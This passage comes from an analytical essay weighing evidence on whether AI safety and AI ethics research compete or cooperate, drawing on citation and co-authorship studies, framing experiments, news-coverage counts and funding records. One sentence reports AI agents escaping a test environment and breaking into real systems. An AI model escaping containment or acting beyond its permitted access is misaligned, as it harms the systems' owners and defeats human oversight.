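Comparing the risks that papers discuss with the methods they work on comes closer to testing whether researchers act on the concerns they mention. In each of the three rarer modes, between 42% and 50% of papers dealt with discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Yet only 18% to 25% worked on fairness methods, such as techniques for measuring and reducing unfair outcomes, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. A critic could conclude that researchers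 who discuss or draw on the other field raise discrimination as a concern but leave the work on it to others.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. None of these differences was significant after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh corrected for the number of comparisons they made, so chance could explain them. The groups also differ in composition, since half of the disengaged papers come from ethics conferences, where fairness methods are a speciality, while about two-thirds of the coexisting papers come from AI safety. Composition cannot explain the result for the confronting papers, most of which come from AI ethics, but those papers contain little technical work of any kind. None of the 91 bridging or confronting papers included work on robustness against errors and attacks, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. People who write about how the two fields relate seem to write mostly about values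 and governance, and the lack of a fairness metric does not make such work insincere.

The two fields engage each other most directly on questions of values. Moral reasoning came up in about 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confronting papers. Reward modelling, which means learning from people what a system should aim for, came up in 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confronting papers. Each subject came up in only about 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging authors might use reward modelling to work out whose values a system should embody, while confronting authors doubt that contested values can be combined into a single target. Coexisting papers covered these subjects about as rarely as disengaged ones, which is some evidence that their authors avoid the hard questions.

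Open disagreement about particular risks and remedies was rare even in the papers that engaged most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another language model record the authors' stance each time one of the 163 papers in the rarer modes discussed a risk or remedy. Of 1,254 stances, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified and 1.4% were objections. This suggests a dispute about priorities more than about whether the risks are real, though nobody compared the model's classifications with independent human judgements.

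The two literatures have also become more similar in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may explain some of the recent change. One would expect a shared vocabulary even if the agreement were superficial, so it cannot count against that charge.

### Who writes with whom

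Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration directly, starting with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out the papers on safety or ethics. A paper counted as purely safety or purely ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, by combining each author's papers, and kept the 4,564 who had written at least two.

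They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Let *SS* be the number of co-authorship links between two safety authors, *EE* the number between two ethics authors, and *SE* the number that cross the divide. Homophily is the share of links that stay within one community:

(*SS* + *EE*) / (*SS* + *EE* + *SE*)

The result was 83.1%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the purely safety and purely ethics authors had paired up at random. Roytburg and Miller's figure also easily passed a stricter test, which keeps the network as it is and shuffles the labels among the authors to account for some people collaborating far more than others. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer science, suggests that a lack of such controls may be one reason earlier studies reported that male scientists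 prefer to work with other men, a finding it did not confirm.

Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within their own community. These figures combine to give exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups. However, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) were mixed, so the calculation either leaves out the people most likely to work across the divide or assigns each of them to one side. Authors can easily qualify as mixed, though. The safety list includes "explainability" and "testing", and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a researcher who studies why software rejects loan applicants could match both without meeting anyone from AI safety.

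Two researchers who have never written together may still be linked by a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors and found that 58% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors and 88% through the best-connected 5%. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, 5% of papers account for over 85% of the bridging connections, but the figures in the detailed results are for authors.

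Roytburg and Miller call these people brokers and describe the network as fragile. When they removed the 400 authors with the most collaborators, homophily rose to 90.7%, meaning the share of links that crossed the divide fell from 16.9% to 9.3%.

But most research networks depend on a few prolific people. To see whether this one was unusual, Roytburg and Miller compared it with versions in which they had shuffled the authors' labels or rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links. The table gives the share of safety–ethics chains that ran through the top 5% of authors:

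| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the safety and ethics labels removes the divide between the two fields but keeps the prolific authors, and the figures hardly change. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls far faster in the real network than in the comparison versions, but these figures do not support that. The network does depend on brokers, but this is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

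AI safety and AI ethics authors are somewhat less connected to each other than chance would predict. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% expected if the community labels were shuffled. But they connected even fewer pairs within AI ethics (15.0%), so part of the apparent gap between the communities may reflect sparse connections among ethics authors.

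### How the methods affect the results

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's counts depend on a language model's judgement. To check it, they scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed in a rarer mode, and 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Raters who agree on 80% of papers when luck would produce 60% have a kappa of 0.5. The humans and the model began at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if they found the reasons justified. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62.

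Some of that rise may come from people correcting real mistakes, since a model can point out a passage that a human reader missed. But seeing a model's answer also sways people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations by theme. Those who saw a model's suggestions adopted enough of them to change the overall distribution of labels, which made the model look more accurate when the researchers judged it against those labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), even expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions.

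Participants in these experiments saw the suggestions before they decided. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had already given their own scores, which may have made the suggestions influence them a little less. Their initial kappas are still the better guide to whether independent readers would score the papers alike. The lower kappa is for integration, the scale that separates coexistence from disengagement, so the count of 72 coexisting papers is especially uncertain.

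The model may also have wrongly classed some papers as disengaged. If 3% of the disengaged papers belonged in another mode, that would add about 100 to the 163 in the rarer modes. A random sample of 100 is too small to rule this out, even if it contains no errors. Disengagement would still be by far the most common mode.

The choice of papers matters at least as much as the scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection includes papers on robots that must touch objects safely and on mislabelled training data, and researchers working on these topics have no obvious reason to discuss AI ethics. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and defined safety more narrowly, as work on highly capable systems. Even so, only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers concerned control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Conference papers are therefore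 poor evidence about the people who campaign about extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out blog posts, where much of the argument takes place.

Silva and Oduro's results suggest that the safety and ethics communities share venues more than concerns. In 2025, the large machine-learning and language-processing conferences published 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. But across the whole period studied, only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The share for safety barely changed while the field's annual output grew more than thirtyfold. Because Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts, they would have missed harms mentioned only in the body of a paper.

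### What silence and co-authorship can reveal

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "deliberate refusal" to address the tensions between the fields, but they mostly measured papers that never refer to the other field. These make up three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers, and most specialists in any subject ignore neighbouring fields. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) reports that language processing researchers increasingly cite their own field, but had only reached the average for all fields by 2022. The 95.4% figure is weak evidence of hostility without the same figure for another pair of fields, such as computer vision and robotics, to show whether it is unusual.

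Interviews are better than author lists for showing why people did or did not work together. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that researchers interviewed for the paper said the two communities have different methods but aligned goals. The paper concludes that limited access to people and knowledge keeps the communities apart. One interviewee had struggled to find experts in human-centred AI. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks planned to include social questions in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. In a bibliometric study, that student might appear to have no interest in ethics.

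The interviews also contain some support for the critics. One researcher described the opportunities for bridging at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as superficial, and said they "didn't quite work this year". Since the team recruited mainly through that association, the interviewees were probably more sympathetic to bridging than most researchers.

Publications are also an imperfect test of political alliances. A union and a safety organisation can draft a detailed bill together without producing an academic paper, and two professors can co-author a paper because a grant required it. The studies weaken any claim that AI safety and AI ethics have merged as research fields, but they cannot show whether people who sign joint statements believe them.

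### Whether bridging would weaken governance

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, in which researchers state their disagreements openly and still work on shared problems. They suggest, for example, that the fields jointly study how one side's safeguards interfere with the other's. But they concede that they may underestimate the value of confrontation, disengagement or coexistence where bridging "might dilute meaningful AI governance". Their own data hint at how that could happen. Among the ethics papers, 7 of the 26 that confronted AI safety discussed public oversight with enforceable authority, compared with 1 of the 21 that bridged. Across both fields, the exploitation of workers, the subject most clearly missing from the "AI pause" letter, came up in about 5 of the 32 confronting papers, 1 of the 59 bridging papers and none of the 72 coexisting papers.

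These numbers are so small that they could be due to chance, and they rest on the coding that nobody checked. The comparison on labour is also between a mostly ethics group and two mostly safety groups. Among the safety papers that bridged, 13 of 38 discussed public oversight, so bridging papers do not always drop the subject. But if the pattern held in a larger sample, critics in AI ethics would have some reason to think that researchers who seek common ground with AI safety give up part of their own agenda to reach it.

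## Experiments and media data on competition for attention

Few people outside research read the papers in those datasets, but the distraction argument is mostly about the public, journalists and legislators. Their total attention to AI risks may be fixed, an assumption that Häggström questions. It may instead grow, either for both kinds of risk or for catastrophic risk alone.

In this invented example, a television network spends 30 minutes a week on present harms from AI and 10 on catastrophic risk. A major warning then doubles its coverage of catastrophic risk. The last column gives *s*, the increase in the total for each extra minute on catastrophic risk.

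| | Present harms (minutes) | Catastrophic risk (minutes) | Present harms' share | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 30 | 10 | 75% | |
| After, if attention is fixed | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| After, if attention grows for catastrophic risk only | 30 | 20 | 60% | 1 |
| After, if attention grows for both | 36 | 20 | 64% | 1.6 |

The share of attention given to present harms falls in every case, even when they gain six minutes. Distinguishing the cases therefore requires measuring the amount of attention present harms receive before and after a warning.

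### What extinction headlines do to readers

The largest experimental test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

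In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

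The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted *P*-value measures how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
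| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, though only one is statistically significant. On the five-point scale, immediate concern rose roughly half to two-thirds as much as existential concern. If ratings measured attention, *s* would be about 1.5 or 1.6, but the capability question is a poor measure. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that the question might mix up how likely a harm is with how much it would matter, so they later asked about each separately.

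The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed significance. It deserves more notice than a stray result usually would because it fits critics' fear that bias or fraud will look trivial beside the end of humanity. The third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, did not reproduce the fall. Its figures imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small fall remains possible but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

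In the third experiment, participants in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. These results match those of the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

A much smaller study, done as a project for a course on AI safety, surveyed 82 students. Some answered questions about AI safety first, and others started with AI bias. Thinking about one subject did not lower concern about the other, as measured by its perceived importance, support for policy and support for research funding. The only significant effect was that students who began with AI safety were more supportive of policies against bias. Students who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other (correlation of 0.28).

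With about 40 students in each group, the survey could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and one significant result among six comparisons might be due to chance. The correlation may just mean that some people worry about technology in general. The survey's results agree with Hoes and Gilardi's but add little to their evidence.

### Why readers differ from newsrooms and legislatures

A participant can give both extinction and discrimination the highest rating, but an editor with one front page or a committee chair with six hearing days has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force a choice, and asked some participants to sign a petition, but their article uses only the ratings to test the distraction argument.

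Critics worry most that after a wave of extinction stories, editors will not commission a story about a wrongful arrest. The experiments could not test this because Hoes and Gilardi chose which headlines people read, so they did not measure how concern changes when such a story never appears. They also tested only five headlines in one sitting, and months of such coverage might have a different effect.

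Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, a more careful claim than the paper's title. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

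The findings still have some bearing on institutions, since editors want readers and politicians want votes. If the public remains more worried about jobs and misinformation than about extinction, editors and politicians have a reason to keep discussing those two concerns. That reason is weaker where the public has little influence, such as at a closed summit or a foundation's board meeting.

### Searches and followers after the 2023 warnings

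The first big wave of extinction warnings came in spring 2023, with the "AI pause" letter in March and a short statement in May that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An informal review at the end of that year compared Google searches before and after these warnings for 14 topics related to AI ethics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, and prominent researchers and organisations. Searches rose for 11 of them.

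This is a weak test, because ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier and interest in everything about AI was growing. The review tried to correct for this with a statistical model that held general interest in AI constant. In that model, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on ten of the topics. It was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and with fewer for copyright and "AI ethics". The model assumes that nothing else affected interest in both existential risk and the other topics, which is unlikely. For example, a lawsuit over training data could increase searches for copyright in a week when extinction was out of the news.

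AI ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and Bender and Meredith Whittaker saw sudden jumps around that time. Both were publicly dismissing the warnings, so some of their new followers may have been interested in the dispute about extinction rather than in the harms the two study.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the same problem of cause and effect about another part of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. ChatGPT might have attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed might have made people worry about extinction. A rise in both investment and talk of extinction would fit either explanation.

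### What newspapers covered

Counts of news stories do not support the claim that extinction dominated coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Each article reported at least one negative effect of AI and could count in several categories.

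| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| – privacy | 13.6% |
| – discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Cognitive risks, such as overreliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

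The figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 26% of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls. The model scored 0.60 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, and the researchers dropped some categories because it did so badly on them, including the concentration of power, a central concern of AI ethics. The counts also give a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page.

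More importantly, the percentages combine almost three years of coverage, so they can't show whether extinction stories pushed out stories about bias for, say, two months in 2023 before coverage of bias recovered. Other media studies have a similar limit. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 articles published since 2022 and found North American coverage more cautionary than coverage in China, India and the Middle East, but a story about either extinction or bias can be cautionary.

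*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second analysis by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, shows why any such count needs narrow categories. It sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into the seven groups of the MIT AI Risk Repository, this time with an F1 of 0.90. In the United States, 20.2% of articles covered discrimination and toxicity, and 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. These similar shares don't establish that the two communities' concerns got equal attention, because the second category included both chatbots with easily broken guardrails, which left-leaning outlets wrote about, and the end of humanity, which right-leaning outlets wrote about.

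Coverage of discrimination was just as mixed. Right-leaning outlets covered it in 36.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 24.9%. The right-leaning articles included complaints that chatbots were skewed against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones described mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and the arrest of a pregnant woman after a false facial-recognition match. More coverage of "discrimination" might therefore not help the people AI ethics researchers are concerned about.

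### The visibility gap

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed claim about institutions. It describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the speculative risks that influential governance initiatives discuss. Its examples are the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among rich democracies. It argues that both focused on technical safety and catastrophe while neglecting the unequal extraction of data, labour and natural resources.

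They also explain why some present harms are easy to overlook. The electricity used to train a model can be measured immediately, but unfair working conditions at a data-labelling contractor or damage around a mine may stay hidden until someone investigates. Poorly documented harms have more trouble getting attention, whether or not people are also discussing extinction.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 academic papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, but they did not measure what the summit or the G7 talks spent time on. They therefore measured only one side of the gap between the research and the talks. A gap is plausible for the summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe. But a gap alone does not show that catastrophic risk drew attention away from present harms. If governments called the summit because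 of catastrophic risk, the alternative might have been no summit, and present harms would have lost no attention.

*Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports on AI by American state committees with research on human–computer interaction. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers, and overreliance on AI in 27% and 32%. AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values came up in 48% of the papers and in none of the reports. The committees may have left that subject to the national government, and one set of reports cannot show a trend. Still, if these committees neglected other harms, discussion of runaway AI was not the reason. A safety advocate could even argue that safety concerns are the ones being overlooked.

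### A test for institutions

A wave of AI warnings in September 2026 would make a good test case. Writing on a conservative media-monitoring site, Bonilla (2026) complained in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that two of the three big American networks were echoing "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse". From the left, Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Neither article measured coverage, though Lennard's is a small example of extinction news prompting a story about present harms.

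Researchers could count minutes of airtime and column inches in the twelve weeks before and the twelve weeks after the warnings. The coders should not know the date of each item. They should code present harms, catastrophic risks and disputes over which matters more as separate categories, because otherwise every article about whether one distracts from the other would count as attention to both. They would also need to record the topics of the remaining news, because a newscast has a fixed length and extra minutes on extinction could replace sport or foreign affairs instead of stories about biased software.

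A simple comparison of before and after would still be misleading, since the American midterm elections in November crowded out other news. The researchers would therefore need outlets that covered the same election but gave the warnings little space. Suppose that weekly coverage of present harms falls from 30 minutes to 27 at the outlets that led with the warnings, and rises from 30 to 34 at the others because of a big lawsuit. The estimated effect of the warnings is then

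(27 − 30) − (34 − 30) = −7 minutes

which is more than twice the visible fall. This works only if the two groups of outlets would otherwise have changed in the same way, so the researchers should check that they had moved together in earlier months.

A study of legislatures would need to cover a longer period, because committees plan hearings far ahead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a starting point. It examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, lists who testified, and codes the testimony in passages of a few lines each. Two of the hearings had titles naming specific present concerns, the future of journalism and election deepfakes. Researchers could time such passages across many committees, starting well before March 2023, to see whether hours on discrimination or labour fell as hours on catastrophe rose.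 They could also check whether the witnesses changed, since a committee could spend as many hours on bias as before but stop inviting the people who study it.

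## Funding records and the dispute over who pays for the agenda

Money is easier to trace than attention, because foundations publish many of their grants and US law requires election committees to name their donors. These records suggest that AI safety and AI ethics rely mostly on different donors, so more funding for one need not mean less for the other. But a few donors supply much of each field's money, and critics suspect that these donors are also paying for the agreement between the two fields.

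### The main funders

The largest philanthropic backer of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that total includes grants for malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and campaigns for more housing. Grants for technical AI safety came to $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

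Critics use a larger figure. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts nearly $490 million for "long-term and existential risk" in 2025, out of roughly $840 million in grants listed in a public database. The socialist magazine says this money went overwhelmingly to AI safety, but the long-term causes it describes also include preparing for pandemics. The database is probably incomplete, since its total falls well short of $1 billion. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online comparison of safety funders, warns that some of Coefficient's AI grants are not public.

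Other safety funders are much smaller. The bulletin reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that year went to AI. The percentage is approximate because its author sorted 89 organisations by reading their websites and assigned each to one or two causes. The AI companies' own AI Safety Fund, described in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, totals just over $10 million. A full count would also include the Future of Life Institute, which makes grants and runs campaigns.

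The nearest counterpart for AI ethics is Humanity AI, a joint initiative of ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced it in October 2025 as a five-year programme, averaging $100 million a year. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the partners had announced just over $18 million in pooled grants and chosen recipients for $8 million of it. The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, received $500,000 each. Data & Society, where Brian Chen works, leads a $3 million project on public education and local decisions about AI.

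Two more funders don't fit neatly into either field. The McGovern Foundation gave over $75 million for AI in 2025, but Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* lists farming advice and disaster relief among the uses. The OpenAI Foundation set up a $50 million fund for nonprofits. The first $40.5 million went to 208 community groups, and the foundation promises another $50 million for 2026 in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

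| Source of money | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, technical AI safety | $157 million | 2025 | More than 200 grants |
| Coefficient, long-term and existential risk | Nearly $490 million | 2025 | Mostly AI safety; overlaps with the row above |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years | Arts, education, democracy, labour and security |
| McGovern Foundation | Over $75 million | 2025 | 149 grants, many of them for using AI |
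| OpenAI Foundation's fund | $50 million | First round | Community groups |

The funding gap between the two fields depends on which figures one compares. Coefficient's $490 million is about five times Humanity AI's yearly average, but its technical safety grants alone are about 1.6 times that average. Neither ratio is very reliable, because Humanity AI also pays for work in art and education that few people would call AI ethics, and its partners make their own grants as well.

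Adding up announcements can also count the same money twice. The safety laboratory FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments for 2025, but *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the sources. In *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, MacArthur described its first $10 million in related grants as aligned with Humanity AI, so they may be part of the $500 million. Outsiders can't check because, according to the grant-writing company Granted AI, none of the ten foundations has disclosed its share.

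### Whether both fields draw on one pool

Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists Humanity AI's ten founding partners, and Good Ventures is not among them. The foundations also announced their $500 million in the same year that Coefficient more than tripled its technical safety grants. If the two fields had been dividing a fixed sum (*s* = 0 in the earlier notation), AI ethics should have lost what AI safety gained. Instead, both grew, though this doesn't show that one caused the other to grow, since donors of every kind were reacting to the spread of AI. The foundations also have yet to pay out most of the $500 million they promised.

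Competition for money is easier to see inside Coefficient. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that "we still face some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". But AI safety competes there with global health or animal welfare for extra money, not with audits of hiring software. Nearly every Coefficient fund also had a bigger budget in 2026.

Some money has crossed between causes. In 2026 Coefficient's global health programme offered $10–30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call covers research, policy and similar work but not new AI tools, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). This work is closer to the usual concerns of AI ethics than to research on controlling a superintelligence. Berger, by contrast, moved towards AI risk after years in global health, having at first doubted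 that it was as important as colleagues believed.

Grants to joint projects are harder to find. Humanity AI gave $500,000 to the Partnership on AI, where companies, academics and civil society meet, and the same amount to an AI programme at the Council on Foreign Relations. Both grants pay for discussion among many kinds of people. A grant for specialists in discrimination and in loss of control to run one project on one budget would be better evidence of a shared agenda, but none of the recipients Humanity AI named in May received a grant of this kind.

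### Paying for researchers and policy staff

Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that AI safety grew out of overlapping communities that money helped bind together. They point to the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for research, media and new organisations in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. Members of the community then took jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which the paper argues guarantees them a continuing say in the global debate.

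Coefficient's own letter supports the factual part of this. In 2019, Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger adds that MATS alumni make up a sizeable part of the safety teams at several of the largest AI companies and some government bodies.

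The charge predates the current coalition. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) wrote that effective altruism was driving AI's research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems. A year later, Politico reported on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. In a commentary on that report, *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), Naked Capitalism complained that the network's members held multiple roles and had links to several influence groups.

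Philanthropies commonly train people and place them where they can be useful, and Humanity AI describes its own grantees as building "talent, evidence, public voice, and public goods". The complaint is stronger when one side supplies most of the advisers. If a committee's staff all came through the same fellowship, the committee might list loss of control as a priority because none of them had studied anything else. Ahmed and colleagues offer good evidence of how the community recruits and spreads its ideas, but showing that its money changed a policy would require comparing offices with funded advisers to similar offices without them.

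### Ties to AI companies

Another accusation comes from people who want AI restrained. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the effective altruism movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. If Williams is right, unions and churches that look to safety groups for leadership on AI have chosen the wrong leaders.

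Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the day Williams's article appeared, and the timing helped the argument. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, observed that the company now employs many new millionaires and billionaires with some attachment to effective altruism. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, had predicted that the sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. A charity that expects gifts of Anthropic shares would be poorer if governments stopped Anthropic from building its next model. Jacobin adds that some safety research, including work on learning from human feedback, has made models more capable without solving alignment.

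These facts establish a conflict of interest but do not show that it has influenced anyone, and some people with close ties to the industry have asked for restraint. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that progress could outpace people's ability to control the results. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses the commitments that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September.

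But these are fairly weak replies to Williams, because supporting a slowdown that binds every competitor hurts a company much less than stopping alone. A better test would be a proposal that Anthropic opposed and that would lower the company's value. If safety groups with Anthropic donors fought for it as hard as groups without such donors, the charge would be much weaker.

### The alleged coordination of the slowdown campaign

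Wang (2026), writing in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, accuses the same movement of roughly the opposite fault. *INVESTIGATION* alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article begins on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into real systems. Two days later, a Democratic and a Republican congressman introduced bills on AI. *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

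Wang's evidence of coordination consists mostly of biographies and donations. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and used to work at Longview. The other, Steven Adler, gave money to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, an election committee that also received money from a group Anthropic supports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helps fund Encode.

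Public records confirm some of this and undercut the rest:

| Claim in the Stanford Review | What the records show |
|---|---|
| The letter asked the government to slow AI development | It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so |
| Adler gave to the Jobs and Democracy PAC | He gave $10,000 of the $20.74 million it had raised by the end of September, about 0.05% |
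| Most of the PAC's money came from Public First | Correct: about 94% came from Public First bodies |
| Anthropic is the main funder of Public First | Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June |

The figures for the PAC come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and those for Anthropic's share come from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, reported the $80 million itself, but even if Anthropic had later given another $20 million, its share would have been only about 40%.

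Wang mentions that Longview, where Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025, received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. That link is weaker than it looks because the fund dissolved in 2022, before Hedley's directorship. The donations to the two congressmen are also weak evidence, because American companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress. Lists that rank a company as a contributor normally combine gifts from its employees and its political committee.

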